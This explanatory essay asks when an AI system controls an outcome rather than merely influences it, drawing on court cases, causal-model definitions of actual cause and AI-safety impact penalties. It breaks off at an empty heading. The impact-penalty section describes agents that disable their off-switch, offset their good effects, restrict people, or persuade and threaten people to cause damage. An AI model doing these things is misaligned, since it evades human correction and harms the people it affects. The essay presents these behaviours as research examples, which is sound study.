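# When an AI system controls an outcome and when it only influences it

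## Influence, control and who needs the distinction

An AI system influences an outcome when it has any causal effect on whether or how the outcome occurs. A weather app, for example, influences how many people carry umbrellas. Control is a stronger relation. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, but few people would say that a weather app controls who carries an umbrella. Writers on AI don't agree on what control adds to influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that even long discussions of humans "losing control" to AI often leave control undefined. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition suits a person or a government, but it is harder to apply to software that scores, ranks or recommends while somebody else makes the final choice.

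Definitions of manipulation, responsibility and impact all depend on where influence ends and control begins. People who define manipulation need to know when an AI system has taken over a person's choice. Lawyers and regulators who assign responsibility need to know when an outcome is the system's doing. Safety researchers who try to limit a system's impact need to know which changes in the world should count toward that limit.

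### What goes wrong when the line is too low or too high

Take manipulation. The simplest way to spot it would be to compare people with how they were before they met the system, and to treat any significant change as harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reject this because people change anyway and often for the better: a news recommender that keeps its readers informed changes their beliefs every day. So that line is too low. Suppose, then, that manipulation required leaving the person no choice at all. The same researchers describe a recommender, trained to maximise engagement, that draws viewers into a long video series and holds them there through their reluctance to waste the time already spent. The viewers press play themselves, every time. On the no-choice definition nothing is wrong, which is hard to accept. (Actual definitions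 of manipulation combine several features, such as covertness and intent.)

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) shows why the distinction matters for responsibility. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay. When OQ asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, withheld the details as a trade secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" and a right to an explanation of such decisions. If only the lender's final act counts as a decision, the applicant gets no explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA has made no decision and the lender generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated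 the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the score was itself a decision, since a poor one led the lender to refuse "in almost all cases".

Legislators sometimes deliberately set a low threshold for influence. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that "materially influence" decisions about loans, jobs, housing and similar matters. The output need only be a more than trivial factor that affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking applicants. A credit score would often qualify even if a careful loan officer weighed it against a dozen other factors. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The low threshold does limited harm because the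 law's duties are modest. A lender must give notice, describe the system's role after an adverse decision, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. If the same threshold triggered liability for the whole loss, the maker of a minor scoring tool would be liable for refusals that officers had mostly decided on their own.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes impact as the worry that an agent will change the world in ways nobody asked for. If the threshold for counting a change against the agent is too low, every action is penalized. An agent that books a plane seat, as instructed, leaves one fewer for everyone else, and if all such changes count against it, it does best by booking nothing. Impact measures therefore compare the agent's effect with some alternative course of events. A threshold that is too high misses real losses, for example by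 counting only actions that alter something and ignoring those that only read. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) presents 60 small test worlds, some containing records that an agent should leave unread because reading can permanently rule out a change it needs later. The paper notes that recent evaluations of side effects in tool use treated a read as at most a wasted call, so an agent could close off its user's options and still get a clean score.

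### Causal models and the but-for test

To claim that a system affected an outcome is to claim something about what would have happened otherwise. Causal models make such claims exact. A causal model consists of variables, which can take different values, and equations that give each variable's dependence on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example:

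- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat's doneness from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The remaining inputs are 1 for yes and 0 for no. With the gas connected, the knob on high, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame and the meat both reach 3.

An intervention sets one variable from outside and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it, so that the flame is low whatever the knob and igniter are doing. The model represents this by replacing the equation for the flame with Flame = 1. The meat is now rare, but the knob is still at high, because intervening on the flame affects the meat and not the knob. Observing a low flame is different, because a person who merely noticed it would reasonably guess that somebody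 had turned the knob down.

The but-for test is an intervention of this kind. Halpern and Hitchcock's *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, which are civil cases about wrongs such as negligence. Under the test, an act is a cause of an injury if and only if the injury would not have occurred without the act. Applying it to the grill means setting Igniter to 0, keeping the other inputs fixed and recalculating. The flame is then 0 and the meat stays raw, so pressing the igniter was a but-for cause of the cooked meat. Connecting the gas and putting the meat on were also but-for causes, and the test does not rank the three. It does not identify oxygen as a cause, because whoever wrote the equations took oxygen for granted and left it out. Halpern and Hitchcock openly accept the limitation that one event can be a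 cause of another in one model but not in a different model of the same events.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) shows how much can depend on the test. Joshua Banka died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. A dealer faces at least twenty years in prison if death "results from" the drug. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed. Neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it, though one thought his death would have been much less likely. The trial judge told the jurors that a contributing cause was enough, and they convicted. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation. Justice Scalia gave the example of a baseball game in which the first batter hits a home run. If his team wins 1–0, the victory resulted from the home run. If the team wins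 5–2, nobody would say so, even though the home run contributed to the score. The justices did not address cases in which the drug would have been enough to kill by itself, where the but-for test has well-known problems.

### Factual cause and legal cause

The Court found it unnecessary to decide Burrage's other question, whether the jury must also find that the death was a foreseeable result of selling the heroin. Foreseeability belongs to a separate stage of the inquiry. Courts in the English-speaking world first settle factual cause, or whether the act contributed to the harm at all, mostly with the but-for test. They then settle legal cause, also called proximate cause, which is whether the law attributes the harm to the person who acted.

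John Gardner, in *Causation in the Law*, illustrates the gap between the stages with a stabbing. The victim would survive if he reached hospital, but a bridge collapses under the ambulance and he drowns. Without the stabbing he would not have been on the bridge, so the attacker is a factual cause of the death. A court is nonetheless unlikely to hold the attacker responsible for it, because the collapse "breaks the chain". (A later act by another person, an intervening act, can have the same result.)

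No definition of legal cause is as precise as the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists the formulas in use, which include requirements that the cause be direct, that the route to the harm not be freakish, and that the harm be foreseeable. Lawyers often treat these formulas as synonyms, but the decided cases show that they are not. The names of the two stages, "factual cause" and "legal cause", are also slightly misleading because, as Gardner observes, juries decide both as questions of fact.

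He also points out that people are sometimes legally liable for harms they did not cause. Employers are liable for the wrongs of employees, and owners may be liable for what their animals or machines do. So deciding whether an AI system controlled a harmful outcome or only influenced it would not settle who has to pay.

### An AI adviser and a loan officer

An invented case, simpler than OQ's, allows exact comparisons. An AI adviser reads a loan application and recommends refusing or approving it, and a human officer then decides. For one application, the probability that the officer refuses is 0.90 if the AI recommends refusal, 0.05 if it recommends approval, and 0.40 if it gives no advice.

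These figures are not yet a causal model, because they don't show how any one officer would have acted under different advice. We assume that advice never backfires, meaning that no officer who would refuse without advice approves when told to refuse, and no officer who would approve without advice refuses when told to approve. Under this assumption, 100 officers facing this application fall into four groups.

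| Officers | After "refuse" | With no advice | After "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 35 | refuse | refuse | approve |
| 50 | refuse | approve | approve |
| 10 | approve | approve | approve |

Now suppose the AI recommended refusal and the officer refused. The advice was a but-for cause if the officer would have approved without it. Of the 100 officers, 90 would have refused after that advice, and 50 of those would have approved if the AI had said nothing. The chance that the advice made the difference is therefore 50 in 90, or about 56%. (If some officers react against the AI's advice, the figure can be anything from 56% to 67%.) A claimant in a civil case has to show that causation is more likely than not, so a civil court that accepted these numbers could find factual cause. A criminal court could not, because it needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. The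 prosecutors in *Burrage* had much the same problem, because their expert could testify only about likelihoods.

Two variants of the example change how much of the decision is left to a human. In the first, the officer follows every recommendation, always refusing after "refuse" and never after "approve". Without advice, the officer would still refuse with probability 0.40. In the second, there is no officer and the AI decides alone.

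The accepting officer shows that the but-for test is a poor measure of control. All 100 such officers refuse when told to, and 60 of them would have approved had the AI been silent. The chance that the advice made the difference has risen only from 56% to 60%, although the officer has given up all judgment and most people would say that the AI's control over the decision had changed completely. Colorado's legislators also drew a distinction here. Their definition of meaningful human review requires that the reviewer have authority to override the decision and not default to the system's output. The accepting officer has the authority but defaults to the output. The bank in OQ's case seems to have done nearly the same.

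The probabilities after each recommendation are the same whether the officer accepts every recommendation or the AI decides alone. The difference is that the officer could refuse but never does. One of the harder questions in defining control is whether a person who never uses such a power still has control.

### Testing definitions against decided cases

A definition of control can be tested by applying it to cases that courts have decided and seeing whether it gives the same verdict. This is a better test than an invented loan, because it is easy to write a definition that fits an invented example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal causation takes a similar approach. It treats official definitions as only a starting point and draws sixteen regularities from how Anglo-American judges actually assign liability for crimes and torts. Judges' decisions are good evidence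 here because judges have no philosophical theory to protect, and their rulings determine whether someone has to pay or goes to prison.

Popular opinion is a less reliable guide when AI is involved. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged harms that a human and an AI had caused together. When both intended the harm, participants assigned more causal responsibility to the human, even if the human was further removed from the harm in the chain of events. They may have been right, but a definition based on such judgments would favour blaming people without any argument for doing so.

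When a definition and a verdict disagree, either may be wrong, and the court's reasons help show which. Suppose someone proposes that only whoever has the final say controls a decision. SCHUFA did not have the final say, so the proposal conflicts with the CJEU's ruling if that ruling is about control. The judges gave two main reasons. The first was that banks almost always followed a poor score. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, argues that this finding is what made the score a decision. The finding counts against the proposal because it is evidence about control. The second reason was that applicants would otherwise have no one to ask for an explanation. This would be equally true if banks followed the score only half the time, so it bears on what the law should protect but hardly on who controlled the loan.

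*Burrage* needs the same care, because the justices were interpreting the words "results from" in a particular statute, and they remarked that Congress could have written "contributing" instead. Their ruling is good evidence of what English speakers mean by "results from", but weaker evidence that a lesser contributor can never be in control.

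## What it takes to be one cause among many

To control an outcome, an AI system must at least contribute to it, which means being one of its actual causes. A system that played no part in a refusal did not control it. The claim that a large enough contribution is control first requires a definition of contribution, which the but-for test does not provide.

### When two causes are each enough

Suppose a bank runs two checks on every loan application. An AI system produces a fraud score, a human examiner reads the file separately, and a flag from either one blocks the loan. Both flag one application, and the bank refuses it. If either flag had been missing, the other would still have blocked the loan. So neither flag was a but-for cause, and by that test the refusal had no cause. Philosophers call cases like this overdetermination.

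Courts faced this problem in lawsuits about railway fires. In *Kingston v. Chicago and North Western Railway*, sparks from a locomotive started a fire northeast of the plaintiff's property, while another fire, of unknown origin, approached from the northwest. The fires met 940 feet north of the property and destroyed it, as either would have done alone. Nobody could divide the damage between them. Justice Owen (1927), writing for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, held the railway liable for the whole loss. He reasoned that if each of two wrongdoers could plead the other's fire as a defence, both would escape liability and the innocent owner would bear the loss.

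These are good reasons for making the railway pay, but they don't explain how a fire that made no difference was a cause. Owen also accepted the rule that a railway owes nothing if its fire merges with one that lightning started. The railway's fire burns the same buildings whether lightning or a careless camper started the other one, so this exception can't be based on what the railway's fire contributed. He mentioned another exception that might be based on contribution, which covers a small fire engulfed by a raging forest fire.

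The Minnesota Supreme Court had taken a stricter position seven years earlier. A peat bog fire, which the plaintiff blamed on a locomotive, merged with other fires during the drought of 1918 and swept over his land. According to Lexplug's study brief *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co*, the court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a "material or substantial element" in the loss, even if the other fires had natural origins and would have been enough to cause it by themselves. A state statute that made railways close to insurers against their own fires supported this result. The court also held that neither the drought nor the violent wind relieved the railway of liability, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes.

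"Substantial" is a vague word for a jury to apply. In *Doull v. Foster*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2021) called the substantial-factor test "unnecessarily confusing" and adopted the but-for test for most negligence cases. In the rare case where two fires converge on one building, the judge tells jurors that they need not apply the but-for test to find causation (Massachusetts Bar Association, 2021). This instruction avoids the wrong verdict but leaves open what jurors should look for instead.

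### The NESS test

Richard Wright, an American tort scholar, proposed a test in 1985, building on work by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). This means that some set of conditions, all of which actually held, was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without that condition.

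For the railway's fire in *Kingston*, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Choose a set of conditions that actually held: the northeast fire, a path of dry fuel to the property, and the absence of anyone able to put the fire out. Leave out the northwest fire.
2. Check that the set is sufficient. It is, since the northeast fire would have destroyed the property alone.
3. Remove the northeast fire from the set. Dry fuel and absent firefighters don't burn anything down, so the fire was necessary to the set.

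The railway's fire was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning, so was the northwest fire. In the bank's case, the sufficient set needs only the AI's flag and the rule that one flag blocks a loan. "Necessary" means something different here than in the but-for test, which requires the act to be necessary for the outcome, given everything else that was going on, whereas the NESS test requires only that it be necessary for some set to be sufficient.

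The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed keeping the but-for test and applying it to both fires together as a "cluster". With neither fire, the property would have survived. Gardner's *Causation in the Law* objects that two arsonists who have never heard of each other don't act together, and that calling them a group merely to rescue a test would be a fiction. The objection has less force for the bank's two checks, because the bank installed both as parts of one process. But an applicant who is told that the checks jointly caused the refusal still doesn't know what the AI contributed.

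A drawback of the NESS test is that it makes contributing to an outcome very easy. Gardner considers a man who is already full of hatred and has a gun within reach. One acquaintance sells him a different gun, which he uses, and another reminds him how much he hates the victim. Neither affects whether the victim dies, yet both contribute to the killing on the NESS test. Hart and Honoré themselves were reluctant to describe such help as straightforwardly causal. Similarly, a loan officer might already have decided to refuse a loan when an AI system drafts a memo for them listing reasons to refuse it. If the officer relies on the memo, it may well count as a contribution, even though the AI hasn't changed the result.

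### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl attacked the same problem with causal models. Their 2005 paper *Causes and Explanations* keeps the but-for question but allows one to ask it in circumstances that differ from the actual ones. Put informally, an act is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

1. The act and the outcome both occurred.
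2. There is a way of fixing some of the other variables, at their actual values or at different ones, such that changing the act would now change the outcome.
3. With the act as it really was, the outcome still occurs under that fixing. It must also occur if one imposes only part of the fixing, or returns any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
4. The cause contains no superfluous parts. (If the flag was enough, "the flag and the rain that morning" is not a cause.)

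To apply this to the two checks, let Score be 1 if the AI flags the application, let Examiner be 1 if the human does, and let Blocked be 1 if at least one of them is 1. In this case, all three are 1. If we hold Examiner at 0, changing Score from 1 to 0 changes Blocked from 1 to 0. Setting Score back to 1 blocks the loan again, whether Examiner is 0 or 1. So the AI's flag was a cause, and by the same argument so was the examiner's, which matches the earlier result from NESS.

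The two tests can part ways when the bank rearranges its process. To save money, the examiner now opens a file only if the AI has let it through. Let Strict be 1 if the examiner would refuse this application on reading it, and let Review be 1 if the examiner actually reads and refuses it. The equations are:

- Review = Strict × (1 − Score)
- Blocked = 1 if Score or Review is 1, and 0 otherwise

The AI flags the application, and the examiner, who would also have refused it, never opens the file. So Score and Strict are 1, Review is 0, and Blocked is 1.

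On a plain reading of NESS, the examiner's strictness was a cause of the refusal, because a strict examiner is enough by itself to guarantee that either the AI or the examiner blocks the loan. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, it was not a cause. Strictness can matter only if we fix Score at 0, in which case the examiner refuses the application. But condition 3 requires the loan to stay blocked when we return Review to its actual value of 0, and the loan instead goes through. The AI's flag is a cause under this definition, because if we hold Review at 0, the loan goes through without the flag.

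The Halpern-Pearl answer is surely the better one, since the examiner never touched the file. Wright can reach the same answer. He discussed a man shot dead just before he could drink poisoned tea, and argued that the poison was not part of any sufficient set because the man never drank it. Similarly, an examiner's strictness can affect the outcome only if the examiner reads the file. This reply is reasonable, but it requires anyone applying NESS to know already which processes ran to completion.

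Halpern and Pearl's definition takes that information from the equations, so the equations have to be right. If the modeller leaves out Review and writes that the loan is blocked whenever Score or Strict is 1, the case looks exactly like the two parallel checks, and the examiner's strictness again counts as a cause. A bank that records its final decisions but not who opened which file may be unable to tell which model is correct.

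Halpern revised the definition in 2015 so that one may fix other variables only at their actual values. Under the revised definition, the two parallel flags are the cause together, and neither is a cause alone. This is close to Mackie's cluster, although each flag still counts as part of a cause.

### Degree of responsibility

All these tests give yes-or-no answers, but control might be a matter of contributing a lot. In their 2004 paper *Responsibility and Blame*, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure how much a cause contributes. They use the version of the definition that allows altered circumstances, and count the alterations. If *k* is the smallest number of other variables whose values have to change before the outcome depends on the act, the act's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). Anything that was not a cause has degree 0.

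Their example is an election with two candidates and 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, no single voter could have changed the result. But if five of them had voted for the loser, the count would have been 6–5, and each of the remaining six would have been decisive. So *k* is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. If the actual count is 6–5, no votes have to change, so each of the six majority voters has degree 1 and the five minority voters have degree 0. At 8–3, two votes would have to change, so each majority voter has degree 1/3.

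These numbers add up to 11/6 after the unanimous vote and 6 after the close one, so they aren't shares and can't by themselves determine how to divide a bill for damages.

A high degree does not amount to control either. In the 6–5 election, six people each have the maximum degree of 1, but it would be odd to say that each of them controlled the result. Any one of them could have reversed it by voting the other way. That is a convincing reason to say a voter had control, in a sense, if she votes last and knows that the others have split 5–5, but a much weaker one if she votes first in a sealed ballot. Her degree is 1 in both cases, so the measure leaves out whatever distinguishes them.

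Chockler and Halpern introduced a separate measure, the degree of blame, to account for what people know. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0. Each has degree of blame 1/10, which is the average of his degree of responsibility across the situations he thinks possible. The degree of blame therefore accounts for ignorance, but it doesn't measure the ability to guide the outcome.

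The measure has a more serious defect, which appears in the worked example of the loan adviser. For 50 of the 100 officers, a recommendation to refuse turns an approval into a refusal, and in each of those cases the advice has degree 1. When the AI decides alone, with no officer, its decision also has degree 1. The measure therefore cannot distinguish an AI whose advice happened to change an officer's decision from an AI that nobody can overrule.

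The degree of responsibility can also change while the AI's powers stay the same. With the parallel fraud checks, the AI's flag has degree 1/2, because the examiner's flag has to change before changing the AI's flag makes a difference. After the bank rearranges the process, the AI's flag has degree 1, because the unopened file already leaves Review at 0. Yet the AI flags the same applications as before, a flag still guarantees a refusal, and every applicant gets the same answer. The degree changes because it depends on how the bank arrives at the refusal, which the rearrangement altered.

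### Where courts want more than contribution

In *Burrage*, the heroin case, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to replace the but-for test with a test of contribution, though overdetermination might be a reason to do so. The government had argued that it was enough for the heroin to have added to the combination of drugs that killed Joshua Banka.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person stops breathing at 3 units of sedation, and that Banka had taken heroin worth 2 units, oxycodone worth 2 and other drugs worth 1. Without the heroin, the total falls from 5 to 3, which is still enough to kill him, so the heroin is not a but-for cause. The heroin is not enough to kill him by itself either. But the heroin and the drugs worth 1 unit are enough together, and would not be without the heroin, so the heroin passes the NESS test. Its degree of responsibility is 1/2, since the heroin would be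 decisive if the oxycodone were taken away.

On facts like these, the Supreme Court's ruling means that the seller escapes the twenty-year minimum. Courts generally convict in the rarer case where one attacker fatally stabs a victim at the same moment as another shoots him. The justices neither accepted nor rejected that rule. They rejected the government's looser test because it did not fit the ordinary meaning of "results from". Justice Scalia also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, who disagreed with parts of his reading of causal language, joined the judgment on that ground. Scalia added that the looser test would be hard to apply. Taken literally, it would cover every contribution, however small, and the government could not say how large one had to be. He asked whether making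 death 50 percent more likely would be enough, or fifteen, or five. But he called such policy questions beside the point, since the Court's job was to apply the statute as Congress wrote it.

Even a but-for cause may be too little. The defendant in a British case was driving his family home in a camper van, on his own side of the road and within the speed limit. A man who had taken heroin and was badly overtired veered across the road, hit the van and died. The van driver could have done nothing to avoid the collision, but he had no insurance and no full licence, and prosecutors charged him with causing death by driving while uninsured and unlicensed. If he had stayed at home, this collision would not have happened. Hughes and Toulson (2013), in *R v Hughes*, held for the UK Supreme Court that he had not caused the death in the sense the statute required. (Lord Hughes, the judge, shares a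 surname with the defendant.)

The judges distinguished conduct that "sets the stage" for an event from conduct that is instrumental in bringing it about. They pointed out that the other driver might just as easily have hit a tree, and nobody would then say that whoever planted the tree had killed him. They required something in the defendant's driving that could properly be criticized and that contributed more than minimally to the death. Driving at 34 mph in a 30 mph zone could qualify if the driver could have stopped in time at 30.

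This standard is demanding. A UK Supreme Court press summary describes a later case in which an uninsured driver who was over the alcohol limit collided with a scooter on a narrow lane, killing its rider. The prosecution accepted that the manner of his driving was not at fault, so the judge followed *Hughes* and directed a not-guilty verdict on the charge of causing death while uninsured. Watson, on Oxford University Press's blog, complains that the ruling arguably negates the offence Parliament created.

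One can defend the result without calling the van driver blameless. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) draws from *Hughes* the principle that people bear causal responsibility only when their conduct creates the kind of risk that the rule they broke is meant to prevent. Compulsory insurance is meant to ensure that injured people are compensated, not to prevent collisions. It is disputed whether this principle is really about causation or is a moral judgment described as causation.

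AI systems often create the conditions in which someone else decides an outcome. Suppose software assigns loan applications to officers at random. One applicant gets a careless officer who misreads her income and refuses her a loan that another officer would have approved. The assignment was a but-for cause of the refusal, with a degree of responsibility of 1, even though the officer made the decision.

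There is a general lesson here about how many causes an event has. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, reports the legal theorist Andrew Simester's complaint that the but-for test is hopelessly over-inclusive, because a defendant's great-grandparents are but-for causes of everything the defendant is. Simester prefers to look for a chain of physical reactions that a forensic scientist might trace. That would remove the great-grandparents from a homicide case. It is less help with an AI adviser, since the electrical signals that carry a recommendation to an officer's screen are equally physical whether the officer obeys it or ignores it. (Simester's approach also has trouble with omissions, such as a score's failure to flag a fraud, which depend on what should have happened instead.)

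### "In control" as causal dependence

Some machine-learning researchers use the word "control" for a relation no stronger than being one cause among many. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) wanted robots to learn faster by concentrating on moments when their actions could matter, such as when a robot arm is close enough to a block to push it. They define an agent as "in control" of an object in a given situation if the object's next state depends on the agent's action. They measure this dependence with mutual information, which here is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the object's next state. It is zero when the action makes no difference.

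The definition works well for their purpose. In a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up and places an object, their method detected moments of influence with an average precision of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Checking only whether the arm was touching the object scored 0.77.

This definition would be far too broad for control over a loan. Suppose an AI adviser can raise the probability of refusal only from 0.40 to 0.41. If the AI is equally likely to choose either action, as their method assumes, the mutual information is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. The adviser would still count as controlling the officer's decision because the decision depends on the advice, just as the weather app would count as controlling who carries an umbrella.

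The size of the measure is more informative than whether it is above zero. Mutual information is about 0.62 bits for the ordinary loan officer, who refuses with probability 0.90 after one recommendation and 0.05 after the other. For the officer who accepts every recommendation, it is one bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. The but-for result rose only from 56% to 60% between the same two officers. But mutual information is also one bit when the AI decides alone, so it too cannot distinguish that case from one where an officer could refuse but never does. It also falls to zero if a human examiner has already blocked the loan, which is the same problem as with the merging fires.

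Seitzer and colleagues acknowledge that, under their definition, when a robot arm is near an object and moves away from it, the movement counts as a cause of where the object stays, because another movement would have knocked it. Every available action is a cause in that situation, so the definition can identify when an agent has influence but not which of its actions exercised it. They considered asking instead what would normally have happened without the action, but decided against it because a "normal" outcome can be hard to compute and because an agent may have no available action that would have no influence.

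## Which alternative the AI's effect is measured against

The result of the but-for test depends on what would have happened without the act, but "without the act" can mean several things. In the loan example, the officer refuses with probability 0.90 after the AI adviser recommends refusal. The size of the AI's effect on that probability depends on the baseline, the alternative course of events used for comparison.

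| Baseline | Chance of refusal | Effect of the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommends approval | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| The AI gives no advice | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| The bank still uses its previous adviser | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The last row assumes that the bank used to employ a consultant, and that officers refused 85 percent of applications like this one after hearing the consultant's advice. All three effects are correct because each is measured against a different alternative, so the applicant's lawyer would presumably quote 0.85 and the AI's vendor would quote 0.05.

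Defining the baseline as a world without the AI leaves open what people would do instead. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines its baseline as the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. For the loan, that gives an effect of 0.50 if the bank would have left its officers to themselves, and 0.05 if it would have kept the consultant. This baseline is useful for separating harm from mere disappointment, because an agent can fall far short of the best possible performance and still leave everyone better off than before.

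### Penalties for changing the world

Safety researchers face the choice of baseline when they design impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by earning numerical rewards. A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room may forget to mention the vase in its way, and nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone. So the designer subtracts a general penalty:

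Total reward = task reward − β × (deviation of the current state from the baseline state)

The number β sets how heavily impact counts. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. One of the simulated worlds is a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry diner. Once the diner eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, and the agent is penalized for that. The agent therefore takes the dish off the belt on its way to its goal, which avoids the penalty and adds no time.

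The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The diner eats in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. In the inaction world the vase breaks, so the unbroken vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives. The agent does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

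Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency*. This baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. The agent is then penalized once for the rescue and gains nothing by undoing it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses this baseline, partly for that reason. But a crude version misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, just as it would be if the agent had done nothing, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run both scenarios forward with the agent idle and compare what happens.

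Removing every incentive to offset also removes the incentive to prevent harm the agent has set in motion. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and a forecast of later effects, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove the penalty. Closing the door is good offsetting, unlike putting the rescued vase back on the belt, because the open door is only a means to the shopping, while the unbroken vase is the purpose of the rescue. It is hard to see how a baseline could distinguish the two cases without information about what the task was for.

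Lindner and colleagues also point out that doing nothing can be dangerous. If an AI system driving on a highway stops acting, the car probably crashes. An impact measure that uses inaction as its baseline would compare safe driving with a crash and count it as a large deviation. They suggest using a policy that experts know to be safe as the baseline instead.

### Attainable utility

A designer also has to decide how to measure deviation. Krakovna and colleagues use the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, so breaking a hundred vases costs more than breaking one. Turner and colleagues measure how far an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that reward as well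 as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The attainable utility penalty adds up the changes:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)|

The sum runs over the auxiliary rewards, and "no-op" is the action of doing nothing. An invented example has two auxiliary rewards, one for delivering the vase to a shelf and one for sweeping the far side of the room.

| Action | Q for delivering the vase | Q for sweeping | Penalty |
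|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Walk around the vase | 6 | 5 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Walk through the vase | 0 | 5 | 6 + 1 = 7 |

Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total for doing nothing, here 10, and multiply it by a weight, which they usually set at 0.67. If the task reward is 1 for the short route and 0.9 for the detour, the short route is worth 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 and the detour 0.9 − 0.07 = 0.83, so the agent takes the detour. In their experiments the auxiliary rewards were random and unrelated to side effects, yet as few as five were enough.

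The robot in the table is penalised for getting better at sweeping as well as for losing the vase. Gains are penalised because an agent that disables its own off-switch improves its ability to pursue most goals, and a measure that penalised only losses would permit this. Even the absolute difference can fail here if the comparison extends only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that has two steps to disable the switch. After one idle step it could still do so, so the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is at most 1, compared with about 250 (at their usual discount rate) if the alternative were shutdown. The remedy is again to run both worlds further forward.

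Attainable utility is a poor guide to how an AI affects a particular person, because it measures the agent's own abilities, which Turner uses as a stand-in for what people can achieve. An AI adviser that wrongly gets somebody's loan refused may be just as able to pursue its other goals as before, and its penalty would then be zero.

### Clinginess and other people's choices

An agent that is penalized for every change it could have affected has reason to stop other people from acting, as the sushi agent does. Turner called such an agent clingy and in 2018 tried to separate its effects from everyone else's. In one of his examples, a machine pushes a vase to the left, which makes it possible for a person to break it, and the person decides to do so. The vase would be whole if the machine had done nothing, so the inaction baseline penalizes the machine for the person's decision. The machine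 can reduce such penalties by keeping people away from vases.

Turner removed the clinginess by comparing the machine's plan with inaction one step at a time and leaving out what people choose to do in response. But this allows the machine to cause damage without penalty by threatening or persuading someone else to do it. He concluded that there may be a basic trade-off, because holding the machine responsible for what people do after it acts encourages it to restrict them, while treating people as incorruptible encourages it to manipulate them. He doubted that any rule free of value judgments could distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who decides to break it.

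The danger that an AI will restrict people may be smaller than it seems, at least under the inaction baseline. Preventing people from acting makes their behaviour very different from what it would have been, so a measure that detects this difference would penalise the restriction. The starting-state baseline doesn't offer this protection, because a world in which nobody acts stays close to its starting state.

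The same trade-off applies to the loan adviser. Penalizing it for every refusal it could have prevented makes recommending approval for every applicant its best strategy. But if officers' decisions never count against it, it can raise the chance of refusal from 0.40 to 0.90 without penalty.

### Building a helper

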